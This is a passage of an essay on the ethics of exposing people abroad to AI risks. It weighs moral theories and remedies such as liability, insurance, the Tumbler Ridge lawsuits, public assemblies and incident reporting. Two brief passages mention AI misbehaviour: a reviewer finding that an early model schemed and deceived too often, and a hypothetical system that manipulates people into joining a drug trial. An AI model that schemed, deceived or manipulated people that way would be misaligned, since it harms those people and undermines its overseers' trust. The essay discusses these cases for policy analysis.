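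Hansson builds his own rule by correcting simpler ones. A rule that accepts any risk that brings someone a greater benefit would allow one person to be sacrificed for another. A rule that requires the greater benefit to go to the person exposed would stop most traffic, because she gains nothing from strangers' driving. She might still agree to let others drive if she may drive too. People can also trade different risks. She may live near a factory whose products she never uses, but use the products of another factory that pollutes someone else's air.

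An exchange like this can still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which the lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. His final rule therefore allows a risk only within a fair social system of risk-taking that leaves the exposed person better off.

The chatbot fails this test because the villagers get nothing in return. It might pass as part of a larger exchange, for example if taxes from the city paid for vaccinations that saved 30 villagers a year. But it is hard to decide which benefits count. The rule allows almost anything if every benefit of modern technology counts, and it is nearly as strict as requiring consent if only this chatbot's benefits do. Steigleder also doubts that anyone could tell whether so many different risks balance out. A fair exchange would be even harder to arrange if the developer were in California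 and the villages in another country, because no single government could make it fair.

### Priority for the worst-off

Prioritarians believe that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. They still add up gains and losses, but give some people's more weight. If the villagers are poorer and each of their deaths counts w times as much as a death in the city, the chatbot may run when:

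100 > 10w

The developer should therefore switch the chatbot off only if a villager's death counts more than ten times as much as a city resident's. Few people would choose a weight that high. With a weight of three, the chatbot would have to save more than 30 people in the city to justify killing ten villagers.

Age could matter as much as wealth. Suppose the ten villagers are children who would each lose 50 years of life, while the 100 people saved are old and would each gain six. The gain is 600 years and the loss is 500, so a simple total would still favour the chatbot. If a child's years count 1.3 times as much, the loss becomes 650 and exceeds the gain. *Fair innings?* proves a related result for one version of prioritarianism. When two people differ only in age, this version always gives the younger person's safety more relative weight than does utilitarianism, the theory that maximises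 total well-being.

*Toward a Responsibility-Catering Prioritarian Ethical Theory of Risk* (Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom, 2018) combines priority for the worst-off with attention to personal responsibility. Considering responsibility wouldn't weaken the villagers' claim, because they did nothing to bring the risk on themselves. The main difficulty with all such views is choosing the weights. With any weights, enough lives saved in the city can still outweigh any number of deaths in the villages.

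### Who has power over whom

In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His mother told the *New York Times*, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." No procedure required anyone to consult the residents. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, report that companies had moved such tests from states like California to Arizona, where the rules were looser.

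Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that this treatment was a form of domination. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will and without penalty. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. In the same way, a company dominates people if their safety depends on its decisions and they can't control or contest its power over them.

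On this view, a developer that runs the chatbot as it pleases wrongs the villagers even if none of them gets ill. The wrong would be much smaller if the villagers could challenge the decision and hold the developer to account, even if the same ten people died. This view explains a complaint that the other theories mostly miss, but it gives little help in deciding how many deaths are too many.

The account also seems to imply that harmless activities are wrong. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park puts strangers at a slight risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination is a reason against imposing a risk, and that the benefits of playing frisbee can outweigh it. They don't think possible future benefits outweigh it in Chandler. But they don't explain how to weigh domination against benefits, and the chatbot's benefit of 100 lives a year is much larger than the benefit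 of a game of frisbee.

### Changing the case

These verdicts depend on facts that the developer or a government could often change. One is how much the two groups overlap. If all two million people used the chatbot and shared the danger from bacteria equally, each person's yearly risk of death would fall by about 1 in 22,000 on balance. Aaron James makes a similar argument for letting ambulances break traffic rules, which puts everyone at slightly greater risk but gives everyone a better chance of reaching hospital in time. Even partial overlap helps. If 11 of the 100 people saved each year were villagers, the chatbot would make the average villager slightly safer.

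It also matters whether people can refuse the risk. Suppose the villagers can use the chatbot, and the danger comes from bad advice it gives in their language instead of from bacteria. A villager who doesn't trust the chatbot can stay safe by not using it, and her refusal doesn't stop anyone else from using it. This removes the problem of stalemate, at least if she has been told about the danger and can get advice elsewhere.

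| Account | Original case | Everyone shares the benefit and the risk | Only people who choose the risk face it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Actual consent | Forbid | Forbid unless everyone agrees | Allow |
| Hypothetical consent (Harsanyi) | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Rights (Steigleder) | Forbid | Allow, with help for victims | Allow if consent is informed and voluntary |
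| Ex ante contractualism | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Ex post contractualism | Allow if numbers break ties | Allow if numbers break ties | Allow |
| Fair exchange (Hansson) | Forbid | Allow if the exchange is fair | Allow if the exchange is fair |
| Priority for the worst-off | Allow unless a villager's death counts more than ten times as much | Allow | Allow |
| Domination | Probably forbid if the developer decides alone | Depends on who controls the decision | Allow if refusing costs people little |

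Compensation makes less difference than overlap does, because nobody can compensate the dead. Suppose instead that ten villagers a year each lose a leg to the infections, and that $500,000 would make up for each loss. The developer could pay the victims afterwards, for a total of $5 million a year. Or, for the same total, it could pay every villager $5 a year in advance and give the victims nothing more.

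Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell someone who has lost a limb that the $5 they got in advance was enough. But someone who cares only about average payouts would, beforehand, value a small advance payment and a larger payment after an injury equally, so ex ante contractualism can't explain what is wrong with paying in advance. Cautious people might prefer the larger payment after an injury, but Endörfer replies that they too would accept a high enough advance payment, and would still have nothing more to claim if they were hurt. On the ex post view, victims must get close to full compensation, and if they do, the chatbot may run even if it only saves people time.

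Compensation also requires someone to identify the victims. Hansson points out that a real harm can be too small to detect even in statistics. If infections already killed 1,000 villagers a year, chance alone would typically move the total by about 30, so ten more deaths would go unnoticed and no family could show that the chatbot was to blame. The developer could instead pay for a clinic that saved 30 villagers a year, which would make the average villager safer than before the chatbot. That would satisfy Hansson's rule much better than a fund that nobody could claim from. The developer would still dominate the villagers, though, because they would depend on its willingness to keep paying.

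Maheshwari and Nyholm care most about who made the decision. Cost-benefit analysis gives the same result whether the developer, a health ministry or a village council decides. Under the domination account, a village council would have a much better claim to accept the risk. A national vote might not help, since people in the city could outvote the villagers.

### Two principles for developing economies

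*Risk and asymmetry in development ethics* (Jonker, 2020) proposes two rules for companies and aid agencies that impose risks on people in poorer countries. A factory owner decides whether to build one emergency exit or two, but the choice matters far more to the workers who might die in a fire. Jonker calls this "choice displacement", meaning that the decision has moved away from the people it matters to most.

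People can reasonably disagree about a risk even if they agree on the probabilities. Suppose someone is choking behind a locked door. A rescuer could kick the door down, or blow it open with explosives that have a small chance of burning down the house. Even if the expected loss is the same, the owner may mind a small chance of losing the house much more than the certain loss of the door. Jonker argues that people making a decision should respond to the attitudes of those they put at risk, because deciding which risks to live with is part of running one's own life.

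His Participation Principle says that people have a claim to take part in a decision to the extent that:

- it puts them at risk
- their participation is practicable
- their participation will make the decision reflect their own attitude to risk.

It isn't enough for a company to ask people how they feel about risk and then decide for them. Workers who need a job may pretend to be bolder than they are so that the company doesn't take its factory elsewhere. The decision may also change people's attitudes toward risk, as moving from farm work to factory work can.

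The Vulnerability Veto applies when participation is infeasible or unreliable. If two options are otherwise equally good, the decision-maker must choose the one that puts vulnerable people at less risk. Jonker has in mind people who could fall into poverty after one piece of bad luck. For example, one version of the chatbot might prevent 100 deaths and cause ten among poor villagers, while another might prevent 92 and cause two. Both save 90 lives on balance, so the Veto requires the second version.

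The Veto is little more than a tie-breaker. It doesn't require the developer to switch the chatbot off, because that would lead to 90 more deaths on balance. If the safer version prevented only 85 deaths and caused two, it would save 83 lives on balance, so the developer could still choose the more dangerous version, which saves 90. The Participation Principle is more demanding, but a company with users in 100 countries could easily claim that participation was impracticable.

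Jonker puts participation first because people who take part may choose any level of risk, even a high one. Caution is only a substitute for asking them, and he criticises the precautionary principle for giving too little protection to people's freedom to decide.

### When caution costs lives

A strict limit can prevent people from accepting a risk that benefits them. Suppose a chatbot would serve a million people in a country with few doctors, and the same people would receive its benefits and bear its risks. It would prevent 110 deaths a year and cause ten. A foreign safety board won't approve it until it causes no more than one death a year, which takes three years to achieve. Over those three years, 300 more people die than if the board had approved it immediately. The delay doesn't benefit these people, because the developer could have kept improving the chatbot after releasing it.

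The board might say that it was protecting the chatbot's users, but they never consented to the delay. If they understood the danger and wanted the chatbot anyway, the board overruled them on a matter of their own survival. Board members probably have their own doctors, so they may compare the chatbot with care that its users can't get, much as critics of the HIV trials compared those trials with treatment in rich countries. Like other regulators, board members could also lose their jobs if bad advice killed ten people, but not if ordinary infections killed 110.

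Every theory that objects to exposing people to danger without asking them also has some reason to object to denying them protection without asking. Steigleder warns that rules can be too strong as well as too weak. In a passage quoted in *Risks and impositions*, Scanlon notes that people who would benefit from a risky project can have good reason to object to stricter safety requirements. The mothers in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria who get answers about their pregnancies from PROMPTS could have made the same objection if its developers had waited another year.

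The paternalism objection doesn't apply to the original case, because a limit that protects the villagers doesn't protect them from their own choices. People in the city can accept a risk for themselves but not for the villagers. They can still argue that switching the chatbot off would cause more deaths than it prevented, but that is the cost-benefit argument again.

### Choosing without alternatives

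Even when people accept a risk, their agreement may not justify the company that offers it. Steigleder argues that when a patient who would otherwise die agrees to a dangerous operation, this is normally enough to justify the surgeon. A worker who would otherwise be unemployed may be just as rational in agreeing to handle dangerous chemicals, but that agreement doesn't justify an employer who could easily have made the work safer. The surgeon didn't cause the patient's illness, whereas the employer is taking advantage of the worker's lack of choice. *Imposing Risks* describes this as exploitation, a wrong distinct from domination.

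A chatbot developer is like the surgeon if it has made its product as safe as it can and people without doctors choose to use it. It is like the employer if it already has a safer version but sells the old one in poorer countries to save money. Heavy use of the chatbot wouldn't show which position the developer is in.

Ignorance also weakens consent. In March 2020 a cleaner at Citigroup learned that she might have been exposed to the coronavirus at work. Maheshwari and Nyholm report her saying that she wouldn't have gone in if she had known. Turning up for her shift showed only that she accepted the risks she knew about. Similarly, someone who believes a chatbot is as reliable as a doctor hasn't accepted the risk of using a less reliable one.

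This reply shows that the developer may be doing wrong, but not that anyone should ban the chatbot. A ban would punish the developer by taking away its users' best option. It is usually better to require the developer to tell people about the danger and fix what it can afford to fix. Steigleder raises a difficulty even with this, asking whether stricter rules would help the worker if they led the employer to stop production. Suppose the safer version would cost the developer $1 million a year. If the developer earns $3 million a year from the country, a regulator can require the safer version and expect the developer to stay. If it earns only $500,000, it will probably leave unless someone else pays the difference, and if it leaves, 100 more people will die each year than if the old version had stayed.

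## Ways to give the exposed a say or a remedy

In most of the cases so far, the people exposed had no vote on the risk and little hope of compensation if it harmed them. Compensation is easier to arrange than a vote because courts already exist, and the prospect of paying it gives developers a financial reason to prevent harm.

### Damages for near misses

An American who sues an AI developer usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that courts apply this test too narrowly. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, it would probably ask whether an AI company had run the standard tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all. Weil would therefore make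 developers strictly liable, which means liable however careful they had been, as people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers already are.

Strict liability doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, since a company can't pay more than it has. He would therefore add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. In his example, a system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The company would pay for those injuries and for the risk that a system willing to deceive people could have caused a catastrophe.

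Suppose a catastrophe would cost H, the company can pay at most A, and there are on average N near misses for every catastrophe. A court that charged H/N for each near miss would make the company face the full expected cost of the catastrophe, provided the company could pay the bill:

H/N ≤ A, or H ≤ N × A

The developer in the earlier example had $50 billion and risked a $1,000 billion disaster, so this works only if there are at least 20 near misses per disaster. A model with a 1% chance of disaster would then have about a 20% chance of a near miss. With a $50 billion penalty for a near miss, the expected penalty would be $10 billion, which equals the expected harm from a disaster (1% of $1,000 billion). With only ten near misses per disaster, the penalty would have to be $100 billion, twice what the company has. Weil accepts that his scheme is unlikely to prevent the most extreme risks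 if near misses are rare.

Full liability could also make a developer too cautious. The same developer keeps only $2 billion of a $10 billion benefit, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it would refuse any risk above 0.2%, while society's limit is 1%. Weil replies that customers would pay higher prices for a product whose benefits were worth the risk. That may be true of a company buying software, but a mother in Kenya who gets free answers about her pregnancy can't pay more, however much she values them.

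In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his law review article, he acknowledges that American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on harm that didn't happen. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change this. Replying to a reader, he also accepts that companies might learn to prevent near misses without doing much to prevent catastrophes. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that such damages might be unconstitutional and would be too vague a signal to make companies more careful. It proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort, charge developers fees and spend the money on research to reduce the risks.

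Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) is a bill on developers' liability for injuries caused by AI. The industry group TechNet (2026) testified that the bill's strict liability was unprecedented and inappropriate for general-purpose technology. Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model bill limited to catastrophic harm. The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when only the developer has access to the evidence.

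An Illinois bill would do nearly the opposite. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), it would protect developers from some lawsuits over disasters that cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety reports and show that it hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly. A merely careless developer could then avoid paying for the largest harms.

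### Insurance and its exclusions

An insurance requirement could make even a company with few assets pay for risk in advance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that premiums spread the expected losses over time, so the company pays whether or not a disaster happens. An insurer can also refuse to cover a model, which brings in a second decision-maker with money at stake.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a system modelled on the liability rules for nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a cap, nobody else would be liable, and insurance would be mandatory. When only one company is liable, victims know whom to sue, and developers can't pass the risk to smaller firms by contract.

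A cap can correct the excessive caution that full liability produces. If the developer in the example had to insure $200 billion of harm and owed nothing beyond that, it would pay for a fifth of the harm and keep a fifth of the benefit. Its limit would be 2/200, or 1%, the same as society's. But a regulator would have to know the developer's share of the benefit to set the cap correctly, and the insurer would have to estimate the probability of harm correctly to set the premium. Insurers would also need far more money than the American nuclear insurance scheme provides, which is about $16 billion per accident. Weil objects that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes.

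Insurers are moving towards covering less AI risk. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three standard exclusion clauses written by the data company Verisk. Under the broadest, a business's general liability policy doesn't cover injury or property damage arising from generative AI. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies covering company directors and professional mistakes. By July 2026 many insurers had asked state regulators for permission to use the Verisk clauses, but nobody knew how many would adopt them. Some may charge more for AI risks instead of excluding them, and older policies may still cover AI risks because they don't mention AI.

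These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. Suppose a clinic with $100,000 in assets relies on a translation tool, and a mistake causes a patient $1 million in harm. If the clinic's policy excludes AI, the patient can recover at most a tenth of the loss from the clinic. A cautious clinic might replace the tool with an interpreter, which would protect patients, but if it couldn't hire one, dropping the tool would harm them. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

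AI developers have little insurance. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025) relays a report that OpenAI had insured itself for up to $300 million against emerging AI risks, though one source said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover 0.03% of a disaster that caused $1 trillion in losses.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

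The clearest test of whether people abroad can recover damages concerns a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two relatives at home and six people at the local secondary school, then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but it hadn't told the police. She opened a second account.

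Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and their families argue that OpenAI should have warned the authorities. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports their claim that two employees who reviewed the shooter's account thought she was a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian authorities. OpenAI said the case didn't meet its threshold for notifying police, which it had set without any input from people in Tumbler Ridge. Altman later apologised. In Energeticcity.ca's *Tumbler Ridge, B.C., families sue Altman and OpenAI over shooting* (2026), the mother of a gravely injured 12-year-old called the decision a game of chance in which the townspeople were "the only people who could ever lose".

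Her family first sued in British Columbia in March, then withdrew the case and sued in California with other families. *Broader remedies, no caps on damages* (Mach, 2026) explains the difference between suing in the two places, based mostly on an interview with one of the plaintiffs' lawyers.

| | British Columbia | California |
|---|---|---|
| Parents of a child who was killed | Almost nothing | Can claim for loss of love and companionship |
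| Pain and suffering | At most about C$475,000 | Generally no cap |
| Punitive damages | Largest award in Canada is C$1.5 million | US awards have run into the billions |

British Columbia's wrongful death law mainly replaces the money the dead person would have provided, so a child's death costs the defendant very little. The highest punitive award in Canadian history is about 0.001% of the more than $100 billion OpenAI raised in its latest funding round. If people harmed in British Columbia could sue only there, OpenAI would have much less financial reason to protect them than to protect Californians.

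OpenAI wants the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting heard in British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that, among other reasons, the company says the witnesses and records are there and the shooting raises questions about local police, mental health care and gun laws. These are fair points, since the plaintiffs will have to show that a warning would have made a difference. The families reply that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California.

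In a separate copyright case brought by Canadian publishers, OpenAI argued for an American court instead. The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI lost that argument on appeal in Ontario in November. The two cases involve different evidence, so the company's positions don't necessarily conflict, but in both it asked to move the case away from the place its opponents chose.

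American courts have previously left foreign victims to sue in their own countries. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, a New York judge dismissed the claims filed in the United States in favour of Indian courts, and the company settled in India for $470 million. British Columbia's appeal court, by contrast, let Guatemalan protesters sue a mining company whose guards had shot them, partly because of the risk of corruption in Guatemala's courts (Tscherning, 2017, *Canadian Mining Operators Abroad*).

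By November 2026 the California court had 41 lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge, including one from the provincial government. OpenAI had also asked the judge to dismiss them all on other grounds, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. If either argument succeeds, it could defeat similar claims by Americans too.

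The families have not recovered damages so far, but the lawsuits have produced information. In early December the judge ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had tried to keep secret (Owen, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). British Columbia's privacy commissioner has found it harder to get records. La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reports that the commissioner asked OpenAI for information, opened an investigation in June and ordered it to comply in September. OpenAI is challenging the order in court.

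These plaintiffs have advantages that most people exposed to AI abroad don't. They live in a rich country, with experienced lawyers and a provincial government on their side. They can also identify the product and the company, while a scam victim in Lagos may not know that AI wrote the message.

### Asking the public

Developers have asked the public how chatbots should behave, and have sometimes changed their rules as a result. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. This model was less biased than one trained on the company's own rules and about as capable. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to the rules for Claude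 3.

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of collecting public views. In 2025, it surveyed more than 1,000 people in 19 countries on how its models should answer difficult requests. Respondents mostly agreed with OpenAI's written rules. Where they disagreed, the company changed some rules but rejected or postponed other changes. Meta and Stanford researchers brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States in 2023 to read briefing material, question experts and discuss chatbots in small groups.

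None of these three exercises asked people how high a probability of serious harm they would accept. Each company also chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. The disability principle is a real change, but a small one compared with deciding whether to release a model.

A sample that represents the world can also miss the people at most risk. If a company picked 1,000 people in proportion to world population, it would probably include no speakers of Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. To learn what Igala speakers think, the company would have to invite many more of them than a proportional sample would include.

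In a citizens' assembly, a government picks people at random, pays their costs and gives them weeks or months to study a question. In 2017, 64% of the members of Ireland's 99-person assembly voted to allow abortion for any reason. The assembly mattered because a binding referendum followed the next year, in which 66% of voters approved a change to the constitution. France's climate assembly of 150 people took about nine months and cost more than €5 million, and President Macron immediately rejected three of its 149 proposals.

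A nine-month assembly is too slow to review each new model, since developers release several a year. It would be better suited to setting a lasting limit, such as the highest risk of catastrophe that people would accept for a given benefit. Experts could then judge whether each model stayed within that limit. Fifty assemblies at the French price would cost about €270 million, which a large developer could afford. But if the developer paid for them, it would also need to give up control of the questions.

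Local consultation can fail because the people who attend aren't typical of those exposed. A village head may invite relatives, and a landowner may speak in favour of a project that will rent their land. The economist Benjamin Olken tested two ways of reducing corruption in road projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Promising a government audit cut missing spending by about eight percentage points, while encouraging more villagers to attend meetings had little effect on average. These are reasons to combine consultation on AI with outside checks, and to choose participants at random instead of letting local leaders pick them.

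### Powers to refuse

In the November 2026 elections, voters in parts of the United States had much more power over data centres. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict construction. Voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, and its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents of the data centres worried about electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution. A vote before construction can prevent the harm, whereas the hearing in Southaven took place when the turbines were already running.

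A company can respond by looking for another town. Suppose it approaches 20 towns, and each has a 95% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one accepts is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The town that accepts a data centre may be the one that most needs the money, as Warren County's farm owners did when they sold their land for the landfill. Local votes also leave out people just across the boundary, who may get the exhaust without a share of the tax revenue. A few thousand voters could also block a data centre that would support useful services for millions. That matters less if the company can build elsewhere, but it would matter a lot if every suitable town refused.

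National governments can block a chatbot. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there, though some Italians used software to get around the block. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after adding information about how it used personal data, a way to object to that use, and an age check. The authority got the product changed, but it was acting to protect privacy rather than to enforce a limit on catastrophic risk.

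A small country has less bargaining power. If a developer earns $2 billion from a model and a country accounts for 0.5% of that, the country can cost the developer $10 million by blocking the model. The developer would have no financial reason to spend $50 million on better safeguards for that country. A group of countries accounting for 20% could threaten a loss of $400 million. They would have to agree on what to demand, but they could reasonably ask for a maximum failure rate in each of their languages.

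Countries could go further and require every government's consent before a developer releases a model anywhere. Even if each of the UN's 193 members independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree would be only 14%. A government could also refuse in order to extract money or protect a local company. It makes more sense for each country to decide for its own territory, as importing countries do under the Basel procedure for hazardous waste. But as with Grok, a national block can't stop misuse from abroad.

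Outside reviewers, who already influence developers, could act on behalf of people in many countries at once. In 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally, because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic released a later version after further training. The advice may have helped, but Anthropic could have ignored it, and its current policy still gives reviewers no power to stop a release.

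A law could give the reviewers that power, but they might then become too friendly with the companies that pay them, or too cautious, as other regulators can be. A public body could reduce the first problem by choosing and paying the reviewers. Reducing excessive caution would require a rule that reviewers also count the harm from delay, and perhaps a deadline for their decision.

### What international bodies can decide

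The United Nations has created two bodies in which countries without a frontier developer can take part. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities each year but may not tell governments what to do. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, voted against.

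The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Governments, companies and civil society groups can use it to compare policies and raise concerns, and the panel's work informs the discussion. Neither body can set a binding limit, block a model, order an inspection or award damages. Both cover only non-military uses of AI.

A government with few AI specialists could still use the panel's findings to decide what to demand from a developer, and a country like Nigeria could use the Dialogue to press for testing in Hausa and Yoruba. But to make a recommendation binding, a government would have to pass its own law or negotiate a treaty. A treaty could take years, and a government may put its relations with Washington or Beijing ahead of the villagers it represents.

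The Global South AI Safety Research Network is closer to the people affected. Its researchers can look for failures that an English test would miss, such as the medical mistranslations that put women in labour at risk. They can advise governments and developers and publish what they find, but they can't force a company to give them access to a model or fix it. A well-funded network could afford thorough tests in ten languages, but the results would have much more effect if a regulator required developers to meet a limit in each one.

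### Telling affected governments

Prompt warnings help a country protect its people. Australia learned of the Medicare breach 29 days after OpenAI had documented it. If OpenAI had been required to send a short warning within 24 hours, Services Australia could have closed the security hole about four weeks earlier. A fuller report could have followed.

Existing rules require developers to report some incidents, but mostly to the government that made the rules. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to its emergency services office, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office, including five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. Neither clearly requires a developer to warn a government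 elsewhere that its people are in danger.

Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, countries adopted a convention that requires a government to notify any other country a radioactive release might affect. An AI version could require developers themselves to report break-ins by AI agents, thefts of dangerous models and serious flaws in safeguards to the countries at risk. It would cost little compared with most other measures. Developers would need a reliable contact in each country, so that warnings don't go to a public inbox.

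Notifying a government doesn't help people whom that government is attacking. A warning to Myanmar's government about hatred of the Rohingya would have been useless or even harmful. Developers should therefore also warn an independent body, and warn the public once doing so won't help attackers.

Duties to report individual users to the police need more care. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 100 of whom are planning a serious attack. A system that detects 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else would report about 100,000 harmless people, or more than 1,100 for every attacker it detects. Some would be novelists, and others would be people in distress who might stop asking for help. In a country with brutal police, a false report could get someone killed. Human reviewers can remove many false alarms, and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say that two reviewers recognised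 the danger. *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (The News International, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since promised better detection of repeat offenders and procedures for referring threats to the police.

### Comparing the devices

The table shows what each device gives the people exposed to a risk, as it works now or, for proposals, as it would work.

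| Device | Informs them | Compensates them | Lets them refuse | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability, including punitive damages | Sometimes, through court records | Yes, if a court accepts the case and the developer can pay | No | Slow, expensive, and weak against catastrophes without near misses |
| Mandatory insurance | Rarely | Yes, up to the amount of cover | No, though an insurer can | Insurers may lack the money or misjudge the risk |
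| Public input exercises and assemblies | Yes, those who take part | No | Only if a binding vote follows | The organiser chooses the questions, and assemblies take months |
| Local votes on data centres | Yes | Only if they negotiate benefits | Yes | Projects move to poorer towns, and a few voters can block wider benefits |
| National blocks | Sometimes | No | Yes, through their government and only for use inside the country | Small markets have little influence, and users lose the benefits |
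| External review | Yes, if the reviewers publish | No | No | Reviewers may depend on the company or be too cautious |
| UN Dialogue and scientific panel | Yes | No | No | Slow and purely advisory |
| Global South research network | Yes | No | No | Depends on funding and access to models |
| Duty to notify affected governments | Yes, if the government passes on the warning | No, but it can help them make a claim | No | Governments may hide or misuse the information |
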